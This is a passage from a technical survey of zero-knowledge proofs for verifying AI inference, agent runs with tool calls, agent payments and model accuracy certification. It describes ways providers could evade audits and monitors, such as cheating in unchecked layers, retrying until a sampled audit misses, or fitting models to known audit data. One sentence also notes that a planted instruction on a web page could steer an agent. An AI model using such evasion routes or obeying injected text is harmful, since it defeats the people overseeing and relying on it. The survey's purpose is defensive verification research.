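The provider can disclose the system prompt, or commit to it and prove that the model read the committed text. NanoZK allows the second option by letting the prover keep the input secret from the verifier. If the commitment stays the same across requests, the verifier knows the instructions haven't changed. To learn what the instructions are, the verifier would need someone trustworthy to read them, or a further proof about their content.

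The same applies to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The answer depends on that reasoning, so the proof must cover it even if the customer never sees it. A FlashProve proof covers only the token positions selected for checking, and someone could change the rest of the text without affecting the proof, so the verifier must also check which parts of a reply the proof covers.

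Wang points out that the provider still reads the customer's prompt, as in any ordinary service, even when the proof hides it from the verifier.

### The provider's cooperation and the reference commitment

A receiving agent can notarize a session with a web service without the service's help, but it can't produce a proof of inference by itself, because the prover needs the model's weights. The model's provider has to run the proving software and pay for the extra computation.

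Providers have their own reasons to do so. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, verifiable inference can help developers protect deployed models from tampering and insider threats. A proof could also solve the problem with intermediaries such as RedPill. If OpenAI attached a proof to each reply, RedPill could pass it on, and the agent could check it without trusting RedPill. RedPill couldn't make the proof because it doesn't have OpenAI's weights.

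The agent also needs the right commitment to check against. A dishonest service could commit to a small model, claim that the commitment is for a large one, and give a valid proof with every reply. Ticong concludes that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. For a model with public weights, that party could be anyone who has compared the commitment with the published weights. For a private model, an independent evaluator could test it, require a proof for each test reply, and publish the commitment along with the results. If the proofs a customer receives verify against the same commitment, the customer knows that the replies came from the model the evaluator tested.

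### Proving only selected responses

A provider can prove a sample of its responses after sending them. Gong and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the provider answers at normal speed and an auditor later selects some of the responses. The provider then repeats the computation for those responses and generates proofs, so customers don't have to wait for the proofs.

Proving a response takes 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, so proving every response is impractical for most services. Proving one in a hundred would add 72% to 94% to the provider's GPU time, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7% to 9%.

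This only works if the provider publishes the commitment to the weights before it answers, and signs each response together with a hash of the full input and the seed. Otherwise, it could choose the weights, input or seed later to suit the audit. The provider must also be able to reproduce each response exactly, which again requires integer arithmetic or some tolerance in the check. The auditor has to select responses in a way the provider can't predict, and a refusal to prove one has to count as a failure.

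Whether an audit is enough depends on how often a provider must cheat to benefit. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often. If it does so for 5% of responses, an audit of 60 random responses has about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^60). If a provider falsifies only one response out of 100,000, the same audit has a 0.06% chance of finding it.

Random audits are a reasonable defense against a provider that cuts corners, but a poor one against somebody who tampers with one valuable trade. For such a trade, the receiving agent can ask for a proof of the specific response it relies on. The proof can arrive after the agent acts if the agent can still cancel the trade or recover its losses. Otherwise, the agent has to wait for the proof before acting.

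Auditors can also save work by checking only some of a model's layers. Wang ranks the layers by how strongly errors in them affect the output. For GPT-2, checking the top half of this ranking covers 64.7% of the total effect, compared with 54.3% for a random half. A provider that knew which layers the auditor would check could cheat in the others, so the selection must stay secret until the provider has answered. Wang states that full soundness still requires checking every layer.

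## Proving a whole agent run, including its tool calls

A proof of inference takes the input text as given. When an agent uses a tool, the result becomes part of the input to the next model call, and the proof doesn't show whether that result was altered first. Suppose a purchasing agent looks up a supplier's price. The tool returns 84 euros, the provider changes this to 48, and the model recommends buying. A proof of that model call still verifies, because the model did recommend buying when given a price of 48. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a recent design for proving the replies of commercial models, lists the truth of external tool outputs as something it doesn't protect.

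*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the proofs of the model calls and tool calls into one proof of the entire run. It guards against the provider, which often runs both the model and tools such as web search, whereas VET guards against the agent's host. Even if the code that passes calls and results back and forth runs on the user's device, the user can't see what happens behind the provider's interface.

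### From the tokens to the reply

A zkAgent proof covers four stages of each model call:

1. Token lookup: the model replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. If the proof started after this stage, a provider could show the text "84" and give the model the numbers for "48".
2. Position: the model adds information about where each token stands, so that "A owes B" differs from "B owes A".
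3. The layers, which do most of the arithmetic.
4. Decoding: the model chooses the next token from the scores.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems proved only the model's layers, and only for a single inference. DeepProve has since covered whole replies. For the model's part of an agent run, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) also proves random sampling from a fixed seed and the rule that decides when a reply ends. Without proof of the stopping rule, a provider could cut a reply short and prove only the part it kept. In an agent run, the missing part might be a warning or a second tool call.

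### Tying a tool result to the model calls

zkAgent accepts two kinds of evidence for a tool result: a web proof that a named server sent it, or a zkVM proof that a named program computed it. Either one becomes a sub-proof inside the proof of the run.

A genuine tool result isn't enough by itself, because the provider could attach it to the wrong transcript. Three things have to match:

- The tool's input is the one the model wrote in its call. Otherwise, the provider could look up a different supplier.
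- The result is what the named server or program returned for that input.
- The tokens the model reads next spell out that result. Otherwise, the provider could prove a price of 84 and show the model 48.

The last match needs fixed rules for turning a result into tokens. A web page might contain text that imitates the markers between messages, and the model could read part of the page as a message from the user. Song prevents this by converting tool results into tokens separately from the rest of the conversation and allowing real markers only in the parts that the system writes.

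*Binding Agent ID* proposes a different way to link the steps. For each turn t, the agent's state is

S_t = (S_(t−1), q_t, a_t, o_t)

where q_t is the query, a_t is the model's response and o_t is the tool's output. *Binding Agent ID* makes one zkVM proof per turn, which checks the response's source, the tool's execution and the new state, and commits to the state with a hash. Each turn has to start from the previous turn's hash, so removing a turn from the middle breaks the chain. The model runs on a remote service, and the proof covers where its response came from but not how the model computed it. zkAgent proves that computation as well.

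### What a zkVM proves about a tool

A zkVM runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly, so nobody has to translate the program into equations by hand. The proof shows that a program with a specific hash produced a specific output from given public inputs and possibly some private ones.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) gives an agent a cryptographic identity on a blockchain and uses a zkVM called SP1, for which the developer writes small programs in Rust. One such program reads the agent's secret key, derives a second secret from it, and checks that the key matches the agent's public key. It outputs only the public key and a hash of the second secret. Anyone can check that the program used the secret key correctly, though the key never leaves the machine.

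SP1 first makes a proof of several megabytes, which takes relatively little computation. It can then wrap this in a Groth16 proof, which is about 1.5 KB including the public values. The blockchain needs the shorter proof, but an agent that can receive a few megabytes could check the first one directly.

A zkVM suits tools that do a modest amount of work and whose results depend only on their inputs, such as adding up invoices, comparing dates or running a small test on a piece of code. Proving takes far more computation than running the program, so a large language model is a poor fit. A web search needs a web proof instead, because its result depends on a server outside the program.

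Some tools need both kinds of proof. If a tool downloads a month of prices and averages them, a web proof can cover the download and a zkVM proof can cover the average. Both proofs must refer to the same commitment, or the provider could download one set of prices and average another.

The verifier also has to know what the program does. A program called "lowest_price" could return the highest price and still come with a valid proof. Someone has to review the code and publish its hash. Even then, a bug in the zkVM could let a false result through.

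### One pass over a finished transcript

zkAgent waits until the run is over and then proves the complete transcript in a single forward pass of the model, as DeepProve does for a single reply. Wang and colleagues call this one-shot transcript proving. Unlike a reply, a transcript also contains tokens that the model didn't write. Here is a run of four tokens:

| Position | Token | Written by | What the proof checks |
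| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | price? | user | it matches the request |
| 2 | lookup | model | it has the top score after "price?" |
| 3 | 48 | tool | it matches the tool's sub-proof |
| 4 | buy | model | it has the top score after "price? lookup 48" |

The model may have expected a different token in position 3, but that doesn't matter, because the tool supplied it.

As in a single reply, the scores at each position depend only on the text so far. The model's *causal mask* ensures this by giving later tokens a share of zero when the model combines information across tokens. Position 2 might take 0.3 from "price?" and 0.7 from "lookup", but it takes nothing from "48" or "buy". One pass therefore produces the scores for both the model's choices.

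*VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same shortcut without a cryptographic proof. Its verifiers check a reply by running the prompt and the reply through the model together, which replaces many sequential steps with one parallel pass.

If the provider proved each token separately, every proof would have to cover all the text up to that token, unless the provider committed to the intermediate results and reused them. Without that reuse, the proofs for 512 tokens would cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions, about 256 times as many as in the single pass.

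The disadvantage is that the proof arrives only after the run has finished. If the agent pays an invoice halfway through, the proof can later reveal that the provider forged the invoice, but it can't stop the payment.

### Rounding that later tokens can't affect

The single pass gives the right answer only if rounding at each position, like attention under the causal mask, doesn't depend on later tokens. Many rounding schemes set their step size from the largest number in the data. If the whole transcript shares one step size, a later token can change how the model rounds the numbers at an earlier position.

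Suppose a scheme must represent every number as an integer from 0 to 15, so it sets the step to one fifteenth of the largest number. After "price?", "lookup" scores 3.2 and "buy" scores 2.9. With 3.2 as the largest number, the step is about 0.213, so the scores become 15 and 14, and the model chooses "lookup". In the four-token pass, the token "48" produces a value of 15, so the step becomes 1 and both scores become 3. If the rule for ties favors "buy", the proof supports a different decision from the one the model made.

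An honest provider might then be unable to prove its own run, and a dishonest one could add text at the end of a transcript to change which earlier choices pass the check.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by deriving the rounding from the model's weights, which don't change with the input. The weights can be enough to set a safe range. Before many of its multiplications, GPT-2, for example, rescales its 768 numbers so that the square root of the sum of their squares is at most √768, or about 27.7. If the same measure for a row of weights is 2, the product of that row and the 768 numbers can't exceed 55.4 in size for any input text.

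zkAgent's scheme is also unconditionally complete, which means that an honest provider can prove any transcript. This matters for privacy as well as reliability. Song shows that if numerical accidents sometimes prevent a proof, the failures gradually reveal information about the model's hidden values.

Rounding can depend on the input as long as it doesn't depend on later tokens. Sable, for example, sets a separate scale for each row of the model's intermediate values. Each row holds the values at one token position, which depend only on the text up to that point, so the order is safe.

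As with single replies, the provider has to serve the rounded model itself. Solberg found that, on ordinary English text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original model at 86.3% of positions. Tool calls are probably more predictable than ordinary text, but one different token could send the agent to a different tool, and the rest of the run would then not match anything in the proof.

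### How long zkAgent takes

| Run | Time to prove | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 512-token transcript | about 205 seconds (0.40 per token) | 0.42 seconds |
| Coding assistant | 99.74 seconds | 0.28 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent proves the GPT-2 transcript 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which would also need 4,361 seconds to verify it. That ratio implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds to prove each token, or almost 44 hours in total. Qu and colleagues report about 25 seconds for one inference. At that speed, zkGPT would prove the transcript in 3.6 hours, and zkAgent would be about 62 times as fast. The first ratio is probably larger because it includes the time zkGPT would spend proving all the earlier text again for every token.

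DeepProve is a more useful comparison. Gailly and colleagues report a GPT-2 rate that works out to about 0.34 seconds per token. This puts the two systems in the same range, and hardware differences could account for much of the remaining gap.

The coding-assistant figure is harder to interpret. The zkAgent abstract says it comes from an end-to-end proof of a real-world run but doesn't give the model or the transcript length. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds would cover about 250 tokens, which is very short for a coding session. A different model would change that estimate, as would time spent on the tools' sub-proofs, so the figure can't be used to predict proving times for other coding runs.

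*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* rejects zkAgent for interactive use because it takes minutes per query, which is a fair description of both runs. A few minutes are acceptable for a report that another agent will read an hour later. In that case, GPT-2's small size is a more serious limitation than the delay.

Newer provers have largely removed that limitation for the model's part of the run. On one GPU, Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. The larger size would fit VeriTrade's 32nd request, which has roughly 12,000 tokens. But Sable proves only that a model produced a reply to a prompt, so a proof of a complete agent run would still need to cover the links between the model and its tools. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights.

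FlashProve-Next reduces the work by checking random samples of the computation, and the provider can keep serving its ordinary floating-point model. At the default settings, though, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. The check can catch a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but it is poorly suited to tool calls, where one wrong token can change an account number.

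### When a second agent receives the result

Suppose a research firm's agent tells a manufacturer's purchasing agent to buy from the supplier at 48 euros, and attaches a proof of its run. The purchasing agent must already know which weight commitment belongs to the model, which servers and programs are acceptable as tools, and which notary to trust. With that information and the transcript, it can check that:

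- the committed model wrote every token attributed to it, including the call to the price tool
- the 48 came from the named server or program in response to that call
- the model received the 48 unchanged and then recommended buying
- the run answers this request, if the transcript contains a random number that the purchasing agent supplied.

The proof doesn't show that the price tool was the right one. The model might have queried a reseller when the supplier's own list had a lower price. The purchasing agent can read the transcript and judge the choice. A proof can also show that a run called a particular tool, so the agent can instead accept only runs that do. If the research firm hides the transcript, the purchasing agent can check only the conditions written into the proof.

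A genuine tool result can also mislead the model. If the supplier's page contains a planted instruction to recommend buying at any price, the model may follow it, and every check above will still pass.

Proving that an agent carried out an action requires evidence from the party the action affects. A zkVM proof can show that a program prepared a correct payment order, but not that the bank received it. A web proof of the bank's confirmation could show that the bank received the order.

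If the purchasing agent passes its decision to a third agent, the third agent may want evidence for both runs. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, so forwarding several would soon become impractical. With recursion, the purchasing agent instead proves that it has checked the earlier proof and sends only the new one. Checking a Sable proof is mostly hashing, with about 4.2 million steps for 4,096 tokens. Solberg has built a circuit for these steps that takes 2.8 microseconds per step, or about 12 seconds in total, but the rest of the recursive system is unfinished.

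The purchasing agent also can't tell whether the research firm discarded other runs. For a single model call, always taking the top-ranked token removes most of the firm's freedom to choose among outputs, but it helps much less when tools return live data. If the price moves between 45 and 55 euros during the day and the model recommends buying below 50, the firm can run the agent every few minutes and send whichever run it prefers, since every run would have a valid proof.

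In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) address a similar problem in audits that prove only part of a model's computation. A cheating provider can try new versions of a false record until the random audit misses the false part, and each attempt takes only 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They therefore want an independent service to accept only one record per request, before anyone knows which parts the audit will cover, and to count retries as part of the original request. For agent runs, such a service could register each request before the first tool call and set a deadline for the proof. The firm could still abandon a run it disliked, but the purchasing agent would see that the proof was missing. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for a missing proof to whoever operates the service.

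## Paying for data that the buyer cannot see in advance

A buying agent doesn't want to pay for data it hasn't seen, and the selling agent doesn't want to show the data first, because the buyer could keep a copy and leave without paying. Yao and colleagues call this the evaluation-disclosure paradox. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve it by letting the seller prove something about the data while it is still encrypted. Payment can then depend on the seller releasing the key.

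### Fair exchange and the need for a third party

Suppose a chemical company's agent wants to buy 1,000 solubility measurements for $50. The exchange is fair if the buyer gets the measurements and the seller gets the $50, or if neither gets anything.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner outline the argument in *Fair Exchange*. Suppose a fair protocol exists, and the buyer can first use the data after receiving the tenth message. The seller sends that message only if it already has the money, since it doesn't trust the buyer to pay afterward. But then the seller could stop after the ninth message and keep the money, so the protocol isn't fair. Splitting the sale into small installments reduces the possible loss without removing it, and helps only if part of the data is worth part of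 the price.

The standard solution is a trusted third party that collects both items, checks each against what the other side ordered, and passes them on. *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, by Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, explains that in blockchain payments the blockchain takes the third party's place. These payments are therefore consistent with the 1980 result. The blockchain can run a *smart contract*, a program that holds money and releases it under rules that neither side can change. Unlike a human trustee, the contract can't inspect the goods privately. Everything sent to it is public, so anyone could read the measurements if the seller deposited them for checking.

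### A payment that buys a key

A *zero-knowledge contingent payment* gets around this by having the contract pay for a key instead of the data. The two agents first agree on a condition that a program can check. For the measurements, it might be that:

- the file has 1,000 rows, each for a different compound
- every row gives a temperature between 20 and 25 °C, which takes the same kind of range check as the cap on an order
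- the laboratory's signature on the file is valid under its public key.

The sale then takes five steps:

1. The seller picks a random key k, encrypts the data D to get c = Enc_k(D), and computes the hash y = SHA256(k).
2. It sends the buyer c, y and a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know k and D such that c = Enc_k(D), y = SHA256(k), and D meets the condition".
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks $50 in a contract. The contract will pay the seller for any input that hashes to y, and will refund the buyer if none arrives by a deadline.
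4. The seller sends k to the contract, which hashes it, compares the result with y and pays.
5. The buyer reads k from the blockchain and decrypts c.

The condition in the statement prevents the seller from encrypting 1,000 rows of random numbers, and the hash prevents it from encrypting the real data under one key and collecting the money with another. The contract also requires the seller's signature, because otherwise a stranger could copy k from the seller's pending transaction and claim the money first.

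The contract does very little computation, however complicated the condition is. Outsiders who read k on the blockchain can't use it, because the seller sent c only to the buyer. The seller has to submit the claim well before the deadline, because if the network publishes k but confirms the claim too late, the buyer may get both the data and the refund.

Gregory Maxwell proposed zero-knowledge contingent payments in 2011 and made the first one on the Bitcoin network in 2016, buying the solution to a 16 × 16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin. According to Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), the proof took about 20 seconds to make on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check.

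The proof system needed a trusted setup, which the buyer ran. Campanelli and colleagues showed that a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof leak part of the secret. Their code extracted the value of a Sudoku cell without payment. The arrangement had seemed safe because only the buyer had to be convinced, and it had no reason to help forge a proof against itself. To prevent the leak, the two sides can generate the parameters jointly, or the seller can check them more thoroughly before using them.

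The method also fails when the buyer only wants to know whether something is true. Suppose an agent would pay a storage company to prove that it still holds the agent's backup files. The agent learns the answer from a zero-knowledge proof that the company has such evidence, so it can leave without paying. Campanelli and colleagues avoid this by changing the statement that the company proves. The company publishes a hash y and proves that it knows an input that hashes to y if the files are intact, and almost certainly doesn't if they aren't. The agent learns which case holds only when the company reveals the input to collect its payment.

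### Selling large files

Encrypting a large file inside a proof takes a lot of computation. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) reports that a 2024 design needed over 40 seconds to prove the encryption of a 128 KiB file. At that rate, a 128 MiB file would take about 11 hours.

Khabbazian's version makes the proving time almost independent of the file's size. The seller first adds redundant entries to the file, so that the buyer can repair a limited number of errors. The seller then generates the slow proof for only a random sample of entries. The sample may miss a few corrupted entries, which the buyer can repair, but it will almost certainly include one if the seller corrupts many. The buyer downloads about twice as much data as in an ordinary transfer. Paying over Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments, cuts the fee from roughly $10 on Ethereum to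 under a cent.

These proofs show only that the encrypted file matches a public commitment, not that its contents meet a condition. A match may be enough for the solubility measurements. If the laboratory signs the commitment along with a note that the file contains 1,000 rows, the buyer can check the signature in the ordinary way.

### Proof-gated settlement for x402

Many agents already pay for services through x402, a standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) describes the usual sequence. An agent requests a resource and receives the web's "402 Payment Required" response with the payment terms. The agent then signs a payment authorization, which an intermediary called a facilitator submits to a blockchain. Payment is usually in USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 million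 payments worth $24 million in x402's first seven months, or about 24 cents each.

x402 doesn't tie the payment to the service. The facilitator checks the signature and the client's balance first, and the money moves later, a separation that *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) identifies as the source of several kinds of bugs. A provider can take the money and withhold its response, or do the work and never get paid. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), clients received a service without a settled payment at rates of up to 5.18%, even with honest facilitators.

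*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* presents a contract called ZkInferenceEscrow, which releases payment for a model's answer only if it receives a valid proof of inference. The provider's quote names one circuit and includes a commitment to the client's input. The client signs every detail of the request, so a facilitator can't alter any of them. The provider returns the answer over the web in under a second and then makes the proof. In a single transaction, the contract checks the proof, pays the provider and publishes the output. If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the client can take its money back.

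Making the proof takes 2 to 22 seconds, depending on the model's size. On a test network, settlement cost about $0.018 per request, or 7.5% of the average x402 payment. A single request uses about 970,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type networks charge for computation. Funding many requests at once and checking proofs in batches of eight cuts gas use by about 84%. After batching, opening the escrow costs more than checking the proofs. The method is practical only for models of up to a few tens of millions of parameters, which can score or classify data but are far smaller than the language models that agents use.

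As with other proofs of inference, the provider can still cheat by registering the circuit of a cheaper model. The developer asked outsiders to rebuild the circuit's verification key from the published model, and three got a matching key. The contract checks only the output that comes with the proof, so a client that acts on the earlier web response should later compare it with that output.

The client has an advantage too, because it gets the answer before the provider is paid. If the provider's proof misses the deadline, the client keeps both the answer and the money. Publishing the output would also let everyone read a data set that is for sale without paying for it. The developer has a design for encrypting the output, but the measurements above don't include it.

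Li and colleagues use enclaves instead of proofs to make payment depend on execution and delivery. Their prototype responds in about 350 milliseconds, but both sides have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### Compensated retrieval for agents

ZkInferenceEscrow assumes that the client already knows which service it wants. Yao and colleagues consider an agent that must choose between documents from several providers without reading them. Their system uses *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers.

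The agent and each provider create a joint key, so neither can decrypt anything alone. The agent sends its query, and each provider returns one encrypted document. The agent then computes an encrypted relevance score and an encrypted hash of each document. The provider sees the decrypted results first, and helps the agent decrypt them only if they don't reveal the document's contents. The agent picks the document with the highest score and keeps its hash, h_1.

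The sale is then a contingent payment. The winning provider encrypts the document again under an ordinary key k and proves that:

- k hashes to the value in the payment contract
- decrypting the file with k gives a document whose hash is h_1.

The second part prevents the provider from selling a different document from the one the agent scored. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) points out that a contingent payment alone doesn't prevent this substitution.

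| Step | Data size | Time | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute the encrypted score | 32 bytes | 0.04 seconds | none |
| Compute the encrypted hash | 32 bytes | 86.72 seconds | none |
| Make the zero-knowledge proof | 16 to 80 bytes | a few seconds | none |
| Lock the payment | any | 14.3 seconds | $0.048 |
| Reveal the key and collect | any | 10.7 seconds | $0.026 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the design is practical, but these figures support that conclusion only for the payment step. Thirty-two bytes is about five words, and the time for the encrypted hash grows roughly in proportion to the input, so a 3,000-character page would take more than two hours. The two fees total about 7 cents, which is small compared with the price of an expensive report but almost a third of the average x402 payment. The fees also rise with demand on the network.

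Both sides could cheat through the scoring. The prototype uses a dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Suppose a document's list is (3, 5). The query (1, 1) gives a score of 8, and (1, 2) gives 13. From these, the agent can work out both numbers without paying. A longer list would take more queries, so a provider would have to limit how often an agent can score the same document. The agent also receives the document's hash before it pays, so it could discover a short document, such as a price, by hashing guesses until one matches, as with zk-MCP's hashed messages.

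A dishonest provider can inflate its score, because it sees the query before it chooses a document. Doubling (3, 5) to (6, 10) raises the second score from 13 to 26 without making the document more relevant. The later proof would still be valid, since it shows only that the agent is buying the document it scored. Yao and colleagues tested the system on random data, so their results don't show whether the scores identify useful documents.

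### Usefulness as a condition

A seller can prove that a dataset contains 1,000 rows signed by a particular laboratory, but usually not that the rows will improve the buyer's solubility model, because that depends on what the buyer already has and what it plans to do. The rows might repeat measurements that the buyer bought last year. The buyer could add a condition that excludes those compounds, but it would have to tell the seller which ones it has or let the seller prove the condition against a hidden list.

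Pagnia and colleagues note that a complete formal description of an item is often impossible to write, and usually laborious when possible. A promise such as "high performance" is too vague to check. A precise test can also fail, because a seller who knows the test can produce something just to pass it. For example, if a buyer accepts any text that contains certain keywords, the seller can string those keywords together.

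*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a proof of usefulness, a system that scores training data by how much the data helps classify examples that the buyer has committed to in advance. The score is a *Shapley value*, which averages a data set's contribution over every order in which the sets could be added. Suppose a model is 50% accurate without either of two sets, 70% with A, 60% with B and 75% with both. A adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 17.5. B's value is 7.5, so A's provider would get 70% of a payment split in proportion to these values.

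ZK-Value uses a faster approximation based on how similar the data points are, which avoids retraining the buyer's model. Generating proofs took 6.2 to 135 seconds for tables of 5,404 to 10,000 rows, and 24 and 38 minutes for two image collections. Checking took less than 4.6 seconds, but the proofs ranged from 356 MB to more than 1 GB.

The proof prevents the marketplace's operator from changing the scores, but the operator still sees everyone's data. Providers can design data to score well on the approximation, and a buyer can back out after learning the scores. The buyer also needs a set of test examples, which an agent looking for a single fact won't have.

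A buyer can instead inspect a random sample and judge it by any standard it likes. Peter Todd's Paypub protocol, from 2014, works this way and doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. If 10% of the 1,000 rows are useless, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one useless row. The seller gives away 3% of the data to make the sale. But if the buyer wants only one document or answer, a sample large enough to judge may be all it needs.

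## Certifying the accuracy of a model whose weights are hidden

A buyer can also use a random sample to judge a model, even if the owner keeps the weights secret. Suppose a clinic's agent sends claims to an insurer, whose private model approves or denies them. A proof of inference can show that the committed model M denied a claim, but the proof would also verify if M denied every claim. It is of little use to the clinic's agent unless the agent knows something about M.

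*Cryptographic model certification* is meant to provide that knowledge. The insurer commits to its model and proves to an auditor that the model reaches a stated accuracy on a set of test claims, without revealing the weights. The auditor then signs the commitment. For each later decision, the insurer proves that the certified model made it. Without these proofs, the insurer could certify one model and use another.

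A prover can build a proof of a model's accuracy from proofs of its individual inferences. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes a system that proves the model's answer to each test question, then either bundles the proofs or combines them into a single proof of the score.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model could be certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data while scoring below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution.

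### A true statement about one set of data

The cryptography worked as designed, but the statement it proved was too weak. Let S be the audit set of n labeled examples. The proof shows that the committed model's *measured error*, the share of S it gets wrong, is at most a threshold t. The auditor wants to know the *true error*, the probability that the model gets a new example wrong. Soundness rules out a false claim about S, but the statement covers only S.

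The measured error is a fair estimate of the true error only if the provider chose the model without knowing the test set S. In many schemes, the provider could see S before committing to a model and choose one that does well on it. The commitment only prevents the provider from changing the model later. Luck and colleagues found that knowing a small fraction of the audit data can be enough to make the measured error misleading.

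Having the provider prove that it trained the model correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the provider also chooses the training data. Nor does it help for the auditor to require a statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data, since the standard tests that Luck and colleagues tried didn't reveal the problem.

They also reviewed nine earlier schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these don't specify clearly when the provider sees the test data, but suggest using public data sets, which a provider can download before it commits. The other three rely on data the provider supplies. Of the three schemes they did not find vulnerable, two check fairness on the queries customers send after deployment.

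The third is an early protocol from *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022). The provider commits to its weights, the buyer publishes a hash of its test set, and both put money in escrow. The buyer reveals the test set only after these steps. If the model misses the accuracy target, the buyer gets the provider's deposit. This protocol already used the correct order in 2022, but Luck and colleagues point out that it came without a formal guarantee about data outside the test set.

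### Commit first, then draw the test data

The repair is a template that Luck and colleagues call commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to the model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n fresh examples at random and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's measured error on these examples is low enough.

The prover must commit to the model before it sees the test data, just as the prover in a Schnorr proof must send its first message before it learns the challenge.

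The template comes with four security definitions. For an accuracy audit with a small margin δ, they are:

- *Completeness*: a provider whose model has a true error of at most t passes, except with a small probability.
- *Binding*: the provider can't change the model after committing to it.
- *Zero knowledge*: the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it meets the standard.
- *Relaxed knowledge soundness*: a provider can pass only if it holds a model with a true error of at most t + 2δ, except with a small probability.

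The last definition fills the gap because it concerns the true error. It has to be relaxed because the auditor tests only a finite sample, whose measured error may differ somewhat from the true error.

Luck and colleagues prove that the template meets these definitions with any commitment scheme and zero-knowledge proof that have the standard properties. An auditor can therefore keep an older proof system and change only the order of the steps. The chance of wrongly passing a bad model is roughly the proof system's error plus the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The proof system's error is negligible, so in practice the sample size determines how reliable the certificate is.

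### What 1,000 fresh samples can show

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. For an accuracy test with n samples, it gives

P(measured accuracy − true accuracy ≥ δ) ≤ exp(−2nδ²)

With 1,000 samples and a margin of 5 percentage points, the exponent is 2 × 1,000 × 0.05² = 5, so the chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by 5 points or more is at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 95% or higher in at most about 7 of 1,000 such audits. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 99% with a probability below 10^(−413).

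The inequality holds for every model, even one the provider designed to cheat, as long as the provider fixed the model before the auditor drew the samples. If the provider saw the samples first, the model's mistakes depend on which samples were drawn, and the inequality no longer applies.

An audit should also avoid failing a good model, so Luck and colleagues use a version of the bound that covers errors in both directions and is twice as large. With a threshold of t = 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points and 10,000 samples, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7%. The chance of failing a model with a true error of 5% or less is at most 2 × exp(−8), about 0.07%, and so is the chance of passing one with a true error above 9%. Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail.

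Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Kang and colleagues estimated the cost for a small image classifier at 2022 cloud prices, allowing a 5% chance of overstating the accuracy by more than the margin:

| Margin | Samples | Cost of the proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 600 | $99.93 |
| 2.5 points | 2,396 | $399.08 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | $2,494.90 |

The bound applies to a single audit. A provider that fails could try again with another auditor, and a 0.7% chance of passing per attempt grows to as much as 49% over 100 attempts, so someone has to count the failures. Kang and colleagues require a large deposit for each model, which makes it expensive for one provider to pose as several.

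Fairness audits need more data. One common measure compares a model's approval rates for two groups, and the bound depends on the size of the smaller group. If that group makes up a tenth of the population, an auditor needs about 10,000 people to get 1,000 from it. Errors in the two rates can also add up, so the template guarantees a gap of at most t + 4δ.

### Language models and the supply of fresh data

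*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to language models. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses texts of 512 tokens. The developer then proves the model's *loss* on those texts, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. The auditor can choose another score, such as the difference in loss between two groups of texts or a measure of toxicity.

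Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds per text for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. On a single Nvidia A100 processor, 1,000 texts would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and 36 hours for the larger one. This is practical for a certificate that many customers can use. But Liang and colleagues got the times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete audit could take longer.

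Their security theorem covers the loss on the chosen texts but not on new ones. To cover new texts, the auditor would have to add a sampling bound. Hoeffding's inequality needs scores with a fixed range, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, but loss has no upper limit, so the auditor would have to cap it or use a different inequality. As with most proofs of inference, the provider would also have to serve the integer version of the model.

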